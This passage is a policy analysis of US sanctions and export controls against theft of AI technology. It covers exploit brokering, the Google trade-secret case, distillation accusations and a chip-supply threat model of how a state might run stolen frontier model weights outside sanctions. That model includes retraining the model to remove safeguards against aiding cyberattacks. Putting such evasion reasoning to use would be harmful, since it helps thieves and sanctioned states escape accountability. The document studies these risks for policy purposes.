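Williams sold them to a Russian broker under written contracts for an initial payment and further payments for technical support, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The broker paid in cryptocurrency. A US attorney put the price at up to $4 million, while eSecurity Planet's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Brokerage* gives about $1.3 million, the sum the court ordered Williams to forfeit. The higher figure was probably the full amount payable under the contracts.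 The contractor lost $35 million, about 27 times the lower figure.

On 24 February 2026 a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison. The same day, the State Department used PAIPA for the first time, against the broker Matrix LLC (which trades as Operation Zero), its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates. OFAC also put all three on the SDN List under an order against malicious cyber activity, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). Such a listing generally also exposes a target's foreign partners to sanctions.

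Operation Zero seems to have had almost no US business of its own to lose (L in the decision rule), and its owner had no known American business that would have raised K. The broker is based in St Petersburg and counts the Russian government among its customers. It sold the stolen tools to buyers outside NATO, according to OODA Loop's *US Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*. It offered rewards for flaws in US-built software, but it did not need an American supplier's permission to look for them.

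The affiliate in the Emirates was more exposed. The State Department said Zelenyuk had set it up to do business in Asia and the Middle East, probably in part to get around sanctions on Russian bank accounts. If the affiliate has a bank account in Dubai, its bank has the same reason to close that account as the Gulf banks that served Iranian front companies. Zelenyuk could replace the company, or pay more of his suppliers in cryptocurrency.

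The sanctions may deter potential sellers more than they deter the broker. Americans who sell Operation Zero an exploit now violate sanctions, even if they developed it themselves, and a researcher in Berlin who sells one risks being added to the sanctions list. These people are easier to deter because many work for Western companies, travel to the United States or keep money there. But Operation Zero has advertised rewards worth millions of dollars, and Williams risked prison for less than that.

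### Linwei Ding and MiraclePlus

The second case concerned AI, but the stolen material was not a model. Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019. According to evidence at his trial, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the material covered the hardware and software that let Google's data centres train large AI models, and included chip blueprints.

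While still at Google, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, in 2023. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

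A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The trade secret convictions stood, and Ding was appealing in October. The case is therefore a poor guide to how Washington would respond to a theft organised by a state.

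On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four other Chinese entities. Since PAIPA does not cover thefts before 5 January 2023, the sanctions had to rest on the last few months of Ding's uploads or on what he did afterwards. They came 31 months after his arrest. By then he was fighting a conviction in California, so his start-up, Zhisuan, probably had few American partners left.

The more important target was MiraclePlus, a Beijing investment firm that runs a startup programme. Ding had applied to the programme, claiming experience with Google's internal systems, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake, which the State Department treated as significant support for the theft. EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) noted that the finding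 did not establish that MiraclePlus itself had taken Google's material.

The remaining three targets were two MiraclePlus funds and a company that one of the funds owns. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) lists the same five penalties for each of them as for Operation Zero. OFAC put them on its Non-SDN Menu-Based Sanctions List and announced no separate cyber sanctions against them that day. A foreign bank or investor that keeps doing business with MiraclePlus may therefore be taking less risk than one that deals with Operation Zero.

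OFAC gave MiraclePlus's partners until 19 January 2027 to end their dealings with it, so much of the effect may not be visible yet. Zhisuan, the start-up MiraclePlus invested in, got no such period. OFAC may have thought that few people still did business with Zhisuan, or may have wanted to treat it more harshly than its investor. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions egregious and promised "necessary measures", according to *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), but did not name any.

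### Investors with and without American ties

MiraclePlus began as the Chinese arm of Y Combinator, an American programme for start-ups. Its head, Lu Qi, told a Chinese news outlet that many Chinese companies had joined Y Combinator for the recognition, which helped them raise money from Chinese investors (KrASIA's *Ex-YC China head Lu Qi on spinning off Y Combinator's Chinese arm*). It is unclear how much American business MiraclePlus still had in 2026. OFAC lists the two sanctioned funds in English as "Miracle Plus RMB Fund I" and "II", which suggests that they raised their money in yuan.

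Suppose two funds are considering investing in a start-up that seems to be using stolen files. Each expects to make $1 million on average and sees a 2% chance of sanctions. The first fund manages money for American pension plans and would lose $100 million if OFAC blocked it, so under the decision rule it should refuse. The second raises only yuan in China and has $200,000 at stake in the United States, so it should invest.

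Seed investors with American ties should be easy to deter, because a small stake in an unproven company is worth so little to them. The first fund would refuse to invest at any risk above 1%. A small refinery that saves hundreds of millions of dollars a year on Iranian oil is much harder to deter. But if the stolen technology is a working frontier model (one of the most capable available), a stake in it could be worth billions.

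A fund's American ties can also matter to the companies it has already backed. Seed investors usually own far less than half of a start-up, so the 50 Percent Rule would not normally block those companies. But an American investor would need a licence to buy out MiraclePlus's shares, and might avoid a company that has MiraclePlus as a shareholder. Founders who hope to raise dollars later therefore have much more reason to choose another backer than founders who expect to raise only yuan.

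Chinese regulators have told leading AI start-ups not to accept American capital without approval, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Startmag's *Not just Manus, everything about China’s crackdown on American capital*. But China's economic planning agency said in May 2026 that it had never barred technology companies from taking foreign investment (MLex's *China denies plans to restrict US investment in AI startups* (2026)). If Bloomberg is right, a policy meant to keep American owners out may also be making these companies harder to sanction.

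Chinese AI companies can raise large sums without American investors. DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in its first funding round, which closed in June 2026, according to The Information.

### Distillation is not theft of weights

The US government's largest accusation of AI theft in 2026 concerned distillation, in which a developer sends another developer's model a large number of requests, saves the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The developer needs a model to start from and enough chips to train it. The resulting model imitates the original, often imperfectly.

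Someone who steals a model's weights gets the model itself. They need chips to run it, but they don't have to train anything or contact the developer again. The developer can try to stop distillation by closing suspicious accounts, but it cannot recall stolen weights.

No government or AI company appears to have publicly confirmed that a state has stolen the weights of a frontier model. This is fairly weak evidence that no state has done so, because a victim might not notice the theft or might keep quiet about it.

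In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build its own model, Kimi K3. *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026) reports that Kratsios also said Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used others in Thailand. The United States bars the sale of this line of chips to Chinese firms.

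The dates suggest that distillation can explain only part of Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable to the public on 9 June, and Kimi K3 appeared about five weeks later. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, it could have used Fable's answers only in the last stage of training. British and American government evaluators found that Kimi K3 was significantly weaker at cyber tasks than other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*. Moonshot may have copied only some of Fable's abilities, or it may have relied less on Fable than Kratsios believed.

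### Could Washington punish distillation?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that when Chinese firms' covert distillation amounted to theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Kratsios called legitimate distillation vital for making smaller, more efficient models, but objected to large-scale, covert distillation aimed at stealing proprietary technology. According to Axios, the administration was treating fraudulent accounts, evasive methods or violations of a company's terms as signs of theft.

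PAIPA fits stolen weights better than distillation. Under US law, a trade secret is information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret and that has value because others don't know it. Weights on a guarded server fit that description well, but answers sold to any paying customer do not. The government could argue that millions of answers together reveal something secret about the model, and that the copier obtained them by fraud. PAIPA leaves the decision to the President, so the government would not have to persuade a court before imposing sanctions, though the sanctioned company could challenge them afterwards.

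The Entity List avoids this legal problem because the Commerce Department can list a company for acting against US national security or foreign policy, without showing that it stole anything. That makes listing easier, but it also means other companies learn less from a listing about which kinds of distillation are forbidden.

Copying is hard to prove under either approach. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models were copied from his company's systems. A developer can see that thousands of accounts are behaving strangely, but may not know who controls them or how the answers were used. Publishing the evidence would also help copiers avoid detection next time.

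Brockman considered distillation "definitely a technical issue" for the companies themselves to solve. His view deserves some weight because OpenAI stands to gain from sanctions on its Chinese competitors. Nvidia's chief executive also opposed a ban on Chinese AI, though Nvidia has an obvious interest in selling chips to the companies that make it. Better defences would work even against a company with no US business, whereas sanctions would not. But a developer that limits suspicious accounts will sometimes turn away honest customers.

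Sanctions could also hurt Americans. More US companies are choosing models like Moonshot's because they are cheaper, and blocking Moonshot would forbid these companies to pay for its services. Moonshot would lose that revenue, so the threat may have some effect. But if a customer runs a downloaded copy of an open model on its own computers, the developer may earn nothing from it, and blocking would hurt the customer more than the developer.

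### Threats that Washington has not carried out

DeepSeek has faced the threat of a listing for longer than Moonshot. In 2025 a committee of US agencies approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List. A State Department official had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence operations. In June 2026 Reuters reported that the administration had held off because it was wary of raising tensions with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). DeepSeek had closed a 50-billion-yuan funding round days before the report.

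DeepSeek and Moonshot were not among the companies sanctioned in October, and the United States does not appear to have listed either by early December. On 19 November, however, the Commerce Department acted against the chips Moonshot was accused of using, through a rule on overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies.

The October targets were much easier to punish than DeepSeek. Zhisuan was a small start-up, and a jury had already convicted its founder. DeepSeek is worth more than $50 billion, and many people would see sanctions on it as an attack on China's AI industry. The chance of being sanctioned (p) may fall as an AI company becomes important to its government, as it does for the largest Chinese banks.

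Even if a threat of sanctions stays open for a year, suppliers may avoid a company that could be listed at any time, and the company may be more careful about how it obtains chips and data. But the company also has time to prepare. Russian banks that expected sanctions adjusted their foreign business in advance, and DeepSeek could similarly stockpile equipment or move to Chinese suppliers, which would weaken the effect of a later listing.

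### Z.ai after its listing

The Commerce Department added Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, to the Entity List in January 2025, accusing it of helping China's military to modernise. The accusation did not involve theft, but Washington later threatened to use the same penalty against distillation, so Z.ai's case shows what a listing might do to a company like DeepSeek.

Z.ai kept raising money. In March 2025 it announced an investment of more than 1 billion yuan from backers that included state funds in Hangzhou. In January 2026 it sold shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange for more than HK$4 billion, or over $500 million. The Entity List restricts goods and technology, so it did not stop investors from buying the shares. The Hangzhou investment suggests that the state was willing to cover some of the company's losses (S in the rule), although local governments in China often invest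 in AI companies that nobody has sanctioned.

The company also kept releasing models, including GLM-4.5 in July 2025, six months after the listing, and several successors. In January 2026 it said it had trained an image model, GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei chips. An image model is usually much smaller than a leading language model, so this did not prove that Z.ai could do without American chips. The same month, it limited new subscriptions to its coding service because it was short of computing power.

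It is hard to say how much of that shortage the listing caused. The United States already restricted sales of the most advanced chips to every Chinese company, listed or not, including DeepSeek and Moonshot. The listing added a licence requirement for other controlled American goods and probably made some foreign suppliers more cautious. Demand for Z.ai's coding service was also growing quickly, which could have caused a shortage even without the listing.

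A proper test would compare several companies on the Entity List with several similar ones that are not on it, but there are too few Chinese AI developers of Z.ai's size to do that well. Without the listing, Z.ai might have released its models sooner or made them stronger. But it raised hundreds of millions of dollars and published new models within a year of being added to the list, so it was clearly able to stay in business. The general shortage of chips was probably a bigger problem for Z.ai than being on the Entity List.

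## Could a state serve a stolen model entirely through such channels?

Z.ai raised hundreds of millions of dollars after its listing but had to limit new subscriptions because it was short of computing power. A thief state, meaning one that has stolen a model's weights or shelters those who did, would probably have the same problem. The banks, shell companies and tokens that carry sanctioned trade could handle the payments, but the state would also need chips to run the model for users. Chips are harder to replace, though how much that matters depends on how many people the state wants to serve.

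### The parts of the service

| Part | Usual supplier | What the supplier could lose in the US | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, an American company | Everything | Huawei and other Chinese makers, smuggled chips, chips rented abroad |
| Data centre and power | Cloud companies, electricity grids | A lot for a large cloud company, little for a state grid | A state-owned data centre |
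| Network access | Telecom operators; American app stores for many users abroad | Little at home, everything for the app stores | A website, domestic app stores |
| Engineers | AI companies and universities | Jobs, travel and savings in the West | People with no plans to go abroad |
| Customers | Agencies, companies, the public | A lot for an exporter, nothing for a spy agency | Customers with no US business |
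| Payments | Banks and card networks | A lot for most large banks | Yuan accounts, shell companies, stablecoins, barter |

Payments are the easiest part to insulate. A Chinese customer can pay in yuan, and a foreign customer could use a shell company or a stablecoin.

Electricity should not be a serious obstacle in China either. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), lists energy and talent among the strengths that let Chinese developers rival American ones.

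Engineers would have to split a large model across many chips, and they might have the weights without the software the developer used to run them. Moving the model from American chips to Chinese ones would add to the work. The House Select Committee on the CCP, a US congressional committee on competition with China, found in 2026 that most Chinese firms still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. About a dozen Chinese chipmakers had alternatives that did not work with one another. Porting a model would take a capable team some time, but they would need to do most of the work only once.

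The United States can block the engineers' property and refuse them visas. These penalties might deter an engineer who hopes to work in California, as they might deter the researchers who sell software flaws to Operation Zero. But an engineer at a military laboratory has probably already given up on working there.

### A service with ten million users

Models read and write text in pieces of words called tokens. Suppose the service has ten million users who each use 10,000 tokens a day. That comes to 100 billion tokens a day, or about 1.16 million a second. If one chip can handle 1,000 tokens a second, the service needs about 1,160 chips, or 3,500 to leave room for busy hours. At $1 per million tokens, it earns $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million a year.

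Iran's crude exports in 2024 were worth more than a thousand times this service's revenue, so a single front company in Dubai could collect all of that revenue without standing out.

In early 2025, DeepSeek published figures for one day of running its V3 and R1 models. They used an average of about 1,800 Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, and about 2,200 at the peak. That day the models processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. DeepSeek calculated that its revenue would have been about $562,000 if it had charged R1's prices for all of them, but its actual revenue was much lower because many users paid nothing.

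Each chip therefore handled nearly 5,000 tokens a second, five times the assumed rate, at an average price of about 72 cents per million tokens. But most of those tokens were input, and more than half of the input was already stored from earlier requests, so processing it took little compute. Each chip generated about 1,070 output tokens a second. The number of chips needed depends on whether the 10,000 tokens a day are mostly documents the user sends or mostly answers.

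| | Assumed figures | DeepSeek's mix of reading and writing | DeepSeek, counting written tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips on average | 1,160 | 230 | 1,080 |
| Chips at the peak | 3,500 | 290 | 1,320 |
| Revenue a year | $36.5 million | $26 million | $122 million |
| Average chips at 1,000 times the use | 1.16 million | 230,000 | 1.08 million |
| Revenue at 1,000 times the use | $36.5 billion | $26 billion | $122 billion |

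DeepSeek's peak was only about a fifth above its average, partly because it gave chips back to its researchers at night. A stolen frontier model might also need more chips than the table suggests. V3 and R1 use only 37 billion of their 671 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) to produce each token. A model that did five times as much computation per token would need roughly five times as many chips.

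The last two rows show what could happen if AI agents used the service. An agent can work for hours on one task, rereading files and trying different approaches, so ten million people could easily use a thousand times as many tokens with agents as they would by asking questions. On the assumed figures, revenue would rise to about 85% of what Iran earned from crude oil in 2024. Collecting that much from abroad would require large banks, but the state would probably struggle to find enough chips long before revenue reached that level.

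The small service might not make money. At DeepSeek's valuation of $2 an hour per chip, 3,500 chips would cost about $61 million a year, well above the assumed revenue of $36.5 million. With DeepSeek's own mix of tokens, 290 chips would cost about $5 million and bring in $26 million. A government might accept a loss if it wanted the service for reasons other than profit.

### Where China gets its chips

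Huawei makes the leading Chinese AI chips. US officials estimated that it could produce no more than about 200,000 advanced ones in 2025, according to the House Select Committee. The committee considered Huawei's Ascend 910C comparable to Nvidia's older H100. *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026) gives a lower estimate of 60–70% of the H100's performance when running language models.

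At 65%, the assumed service would need about 1,800 Ascend chips, or 5,400 with room for busy hours. That is between 1% and 3% of what Huawei could make in 2025. With a thousand times as much use, it would need at least 1.8 million chips, or nine years of production at the 2025 rate. DeepSeek's mix of tokens would reduce this to about 360,000, which is still almost two years of production, and other Chinese companies would want the same chips.

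Huawei has probably increased production since 2025, but not enough to meet demand. At its annual conference in September 2026, it moved up its schedule for new chips but admitted that supply could not keep up, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026). The next model, the Ascend 960, was due to go on sale in 2027 and would still trail Nvidia's best, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

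Much of the shortage comes from China's dependence on foreign suppliers for chip-printing machines and memory. China's main contract chipmaker, SMIC, cannot produce the most advanced processors in large numbers because the Dutch government, at Washington's urging, has kept the most advanced chip-printing machines from China since 2019. Huawei's chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly, and the committee found that China had almost no supply of its own.

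Even chips with a Chinese brand have depended on foreign factories. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, made nearly three million computing parts for a Chinese design firm called Sophgo, which ordered them as its own and passed them to Huawei. Much as an Iranian exchange house does, Huawei had an unlisted company place the order. But TSMC has since faced a possible $1 billion penalty and dropped other suspicious customers, and a chipmaker like TSMC is harder to replace than an intermediary like Sophgo.

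Hart cites a projection that Huawei's Ascend chips will hold about 60% of China's AI chip market by the end of 2026. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that the company's head, Eric Xu, has said they already outsell Nvidia's there. These market shares probably leave out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. They measure chips sold openly in China, which may provide a small part of the computing power that Chinese companies use.

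Chinese companies also buy some American chips legally. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering licences for Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip, and Beijing approved purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. More than 400,000 could reach China's leading AI firms, according to reports cited by the House Select Committee. That is twice Huawei's estimated output for 2025.

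Smuggling may have brought in more than either. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips together drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, that would be 750,000 to one million chips.

Nanos and colleagues draw part of their evidence from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times more servers by value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending there. A server made in Taiwan and resold through Malaysia counts as Taiwanese in China's figures and as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's, so some of the gap has an innocent explanation. The figures also include ordinary servers that China may buy freely. But servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000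 each, which Nanos and colleagues consider too much for anything but AI hardware. The estimate of 1.5 gigawatts also relies on private sources, so outsiders cannot easily check it.

A blockade would do little to stop chip smuggling, even though chips, like oil, have to be physically shipped. The 1,160 chips in the example would fill about 145 servers, which would fit in one large cargo aircraft. In August 2025, US prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals with sending tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China through a front company. They allegedly made at least 21 shipments through Singapore and Malaysia, and the money came from companies in Hong Kong and China that were not the stated buyers.

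Smuggled chips are expensive, however. A rack of Nvidia's B300 chips cost $2.8 million on the black market in November 2026, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). A state that stole a model could afford a few dozen racks for its spies much more easily than a start-up could afford thousands to serve the public.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent Nvidia chips in another country instead of smuggling them. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this was generally legal and that by August a US agency was studying how Chinese firms did it. The House Select Committee cited reports that ByteDance was using about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia through the company Aolani Cloud. The project cost more than $2.5 billion, or about $69,000 a chip. The White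 House accused Moonshot of using chips in Thailand in a similar way.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted such rentals on 19 November 2026. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a lot of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rule also considers where a company's ultimate parent is located, so a company cannot avoid it by renting through a foreign subsidiary.

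The rule measures computing power by multiplying a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with, and sets the limit at 12 million. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. ByteDance's project in Malaysia would be nearly 50 times the limit even if its newer chips were no faster than H100s. The ten-million-user service would need 1,160 chips on the assumed figures, which is over the limit, but it would be well under the limit with DeepSeek's mix of tokens.

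A data centre that already serves such customers above the limit has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing future chip supplies. The limit also covers groups of data centres that share work over a network, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos. It also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the chips are for American companies that meet reporting conditions.

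The BIS rule works much like a secondary sanction that uses chips instead of dollars. A data centre in Malaysia may take its Chinese customer's money in yuan and have no American bank account, but it needs Nvidia's next generation of chips to stay competitive. Losing that supply counts towards its loss (L) in the decision rule, so L stays large even if the company never touches a dollar. The BIS rule also puts pressure on governments. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a country that tolerates evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip licensing. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and BIS issued it at their direction.

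Companies with something to lose reacted within weeks, as the largest Chinese banks did over Russia. Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries, according to a Korean press report cited by Nanos and colleagues. Data centres with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had paused related loans. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of that firm's work, puts the value of delayed or cancelled cloud business at $12.58 billion.

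The rule may not be the only reason for the cancelled orders. Ten days before it took effect, Downing reported that Nvidia had already told its cloud partners to keep at least 51% of their business non-Chinese. The first licence decisions and penalties will be better evidence of the rule's effect than two weeks of cancelled orders.

The rule does not cover chips already in China, and a state could stay under its limit by renting several hundred chips in each of multiple unconnected data centres. Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, Nanos and colleagues noted, but nobody would want to keep stolen weights where American police could seize them. Renting elsewhere is also risky, because the data centre's owner or a foreign intelligence service might copy the weights.

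The same rule also abolished the export-control category for model weights, which the Biden administration created in January 2025 and the US government never enforced. Someone who passes a stolen copy to another country would still risk sanctions and prosecution for theft, but would no longer break an export rule written specifically for weights.

### What a state might do with the model

A state that wants the model for its own agencies needs no customers or payments. Suppose its hackers run 1,000 agents around the clock, each writing 50 tokens a second. If each chip produces 1,000 tokens a second, they would need about 50 such chips, or around 80 Huawei Ascends. Even 100,000 agents would need about 8,000 Ascends, or 4% of Huawei's estimated output for 2025.

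Chinese security agencies already use domestic models. CNAS reported that Unit 61716, the military unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan, has worked with a Chinese firm on a system powered by DeepSeek. An agency could run a stolen frontier model on the same servers instead, and could retrain it to remove the safeguards that stop it from helping with cyberattacks.

Sanctions could take almost nothing from the agency, because it has no US business and earns no money from the model. Its government might also keep the theft secret for years. A chip shortage wouldn't matter either, since the agency needs only fifty chips and the state can take those from someone else.

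A public service inside China would have to find more chips but could still collect all its revenue in yuan. Its operator would need access to a large data centre, but the companies with the most chips, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, could lose the ability to buy American chips if the US blacklisted them. A small company set up to run the stolen model would have nothing to lose, but it would also have few chips. Russian importers short of yuan had the same problem with Chinese banks.

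Beijing could solve this by ordering a state-owned data centre to provide the chips, which would make the operator a sacrificial company, as Kunlun was a sacrificial bank. But Chinese users can already choose among cheap domestic models, many of them free. If those are only a few months behind, the government would be risking a confrontation with Washington, and taking scarce chips from its own companies, for a modest improvement. It might prefer to give the weights quietly to a domestic developer, whose next model would then improve without outsiders being able to easily establish why.

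Selling the service in other countries would bring in foreign money but would require customers willing to risk sanctions. Suppose a manufacturer in Vietnam spends $200,000 a year on an American model and could save 30%, or $60,000, by switching to the stolen one. If it has $20 million of US business to lose, it should refuse if it thinks the chance of being sanctioned is above 0.3%. A local retailer with no US business would accept, but it could also use a legal Chinese model and save nearly as much.

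This makes a stolen model harder to sell at a discount than Iranian oil. A refinery that gives up Iranian crude has to pay the market price for other oil, but a company that turns down the stolen model can download an open one for free and pay only for the computers to run it. The stolen model has to be much better than the open ones to attract many buyers. If it is that good, the United States will probably try harder to find out who is buying it.

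Some foreign governments might still want the stolen model. Huawei was exploring AI chip sales in Malaysia and Egypt in 2026, according to The Straits Times. The state that stole the model could offer a ministry Huawei servers with the model installed, and take payment in yuan or goods. The ministry could then use the model without sending its secrets over the internet. But it would also have a copy of the weights, which it might pass on, perhaps to the United States.

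Sales in Western countries would be the hardest to insulate. Once OFAC had blocked the operator, Americans could not legally pay it, and app stores and card companies would drop it. The operator might hide behind a shell company and offer the model under a new name. CNAS described routing services, such as OpenRouter, that give customers access to many providers' models through one connection. Such a service might unknowingly offer the stolen model, but it could cut off the shell company once someone recognised the model from its answers. The operator would have to keep its disguised sales small to avoid attention.

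Publishing the weights would avoid the need for payments. American cloud companies already offer open models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, even though Anthropic has accused all three of distilling its models. The cloud companies would probably refuse a model they knew was stolen, since its owner could sue them. Other people would download it, and later sanctions could not recall the copies. But the state would lose its exclusive use of the stolen model, and its rivals could study the weights for weaknesses. Publication makes most sense for a government that wants to hurt the American developer more than it wants to earn money.

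### Russia, Iran and North Korea

China is the only one of the four countries that makes AI chips in large numbers. The other three would have to smuggle American chips, buy Chinese ones or rent computers from a Chinese company.

Russia has the most experience buying restricted goods through third countries, and a few hundred servers would add little to what already moves along such routes. Russia could probably run a stolen model for its security services, but a public service for tens of millions of Russians would depend on how many chips China was willing to sell while its own companies were short of them.

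Iran would find even a small data centre hard to protect. The US Navy was blockading its ports in December 2026. Servers can still arrive by land or air, but a building that houses a stolen American model would be an obvious target in a war. Iran might do better to use the model remotely, from a data centre in another country. The November rule covers Iranian companies as well as Chinese ones, and a BIS rule from January 2026 already requires applicants for certain chip licences to list remote users in Iran, Russia and North Korea. A host using Chinese chips would have less reason to worry about either rule.

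North Korea has the money and the hackers. If it received about $1.7 billion for its share of the Binance theft, it could pay for 1,000 chips about 25 times over at the price of ByteDance's Malaysian project. Importing and powering the chips would be harder. North Korea has placed IT workers abroad for years, so it might instead run the model on servers rented in China under a false name. This could work for a few hundred chips, as long as Chinese officials did not object.

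All three countries would therefore depend on China for much of what they needed, as Iran does for its oil sales. Beijing could refuse to help, or demand a copy of the weights in return. If Washington wanted to stop a Russian or North Korean service, pressuring Beijing might work better than sanctioning another target in Moscow or Pyongyang.

### How quickly a stolen model ages

A stolen model keeps working, but its advantage shrinks as other models improve. Suppose a country's own developers are eight months behind the American frontier at the time of the theft. If they keep the same pace, they will have a model about as good eight months later, so the theft gains the country eight months.

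The copiers that Anthropic has accused seem to value the newest model highly. When Anthropic released a new version during one of these campaigns, MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to it within 24 hours, according to CNAS. A thief with only the old weights could not switch like this. It would have to train a successor or steal again, and the first theft would probably have led the developer to improve its security.

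Training takes far more computing power than running a small service. CNAS puts the cost of current training runs at hundreds of millions of dollars and cites a projection that the cost will pass $1 billion by 2027. At $2 per chip-hour, $300 million would buy the use of about 62,500 chips for 100 days, more than 50 times the number the ten-million-user service needs. Chips used for training also have to exchange data constantly, so a developer can't easily split the work among small, distant data centres.

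According to the House Select Committee, Chinese companies have therefore tended to train their best models abroad on American chips and use Chinese chips for less demanding requests. The November rule may reverse this. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may train at home and run their models overseas. The limit on remote access could explain the change, because a company can spread its users' requests among many small sites but needs one large site for training.

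Suppose a rule cutting off access to chips abroad doubled the time a Chinese developer needed between major releases, from six months to a year. The rule would barely affect a small service running a stolen model, but it would seriously delay a domestic replacement. It would also make theft more tempting, because a stolen model stays ahead of domestic ones for longer when they improve slowly.

The stolen copy could help train its own successor. Many American companies hide their models' full reasoning, so a developer that distils one of these models from outside often cannot see it. Someone with the weights can ask the model as many questions as they like and read all of its reasoning. CNAS cites an estimate that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together drew between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. The 1,160 chips in the example could process that many tokens in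 less than four days.

However, the thief has to supply those chips itself, whereas distillation from outside uses the American company's computers. Even with good training data, the thief would need tens of thousands of chips to train a new frontier model. A state with a few hundred could still adjust the stolen model for particular tasks, such as translating a language or attacking a certain kind of network.

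How much the model's ageing matters depends on its use. A police agency that uses it to sort intercepted messages loses little when a better one appears, but a company selling it to the public would lose customers within months. Hackers could keep using it against the many old systems that remain unprotected for years, though defenders with newer models may find and fix the most valuable flaws first.
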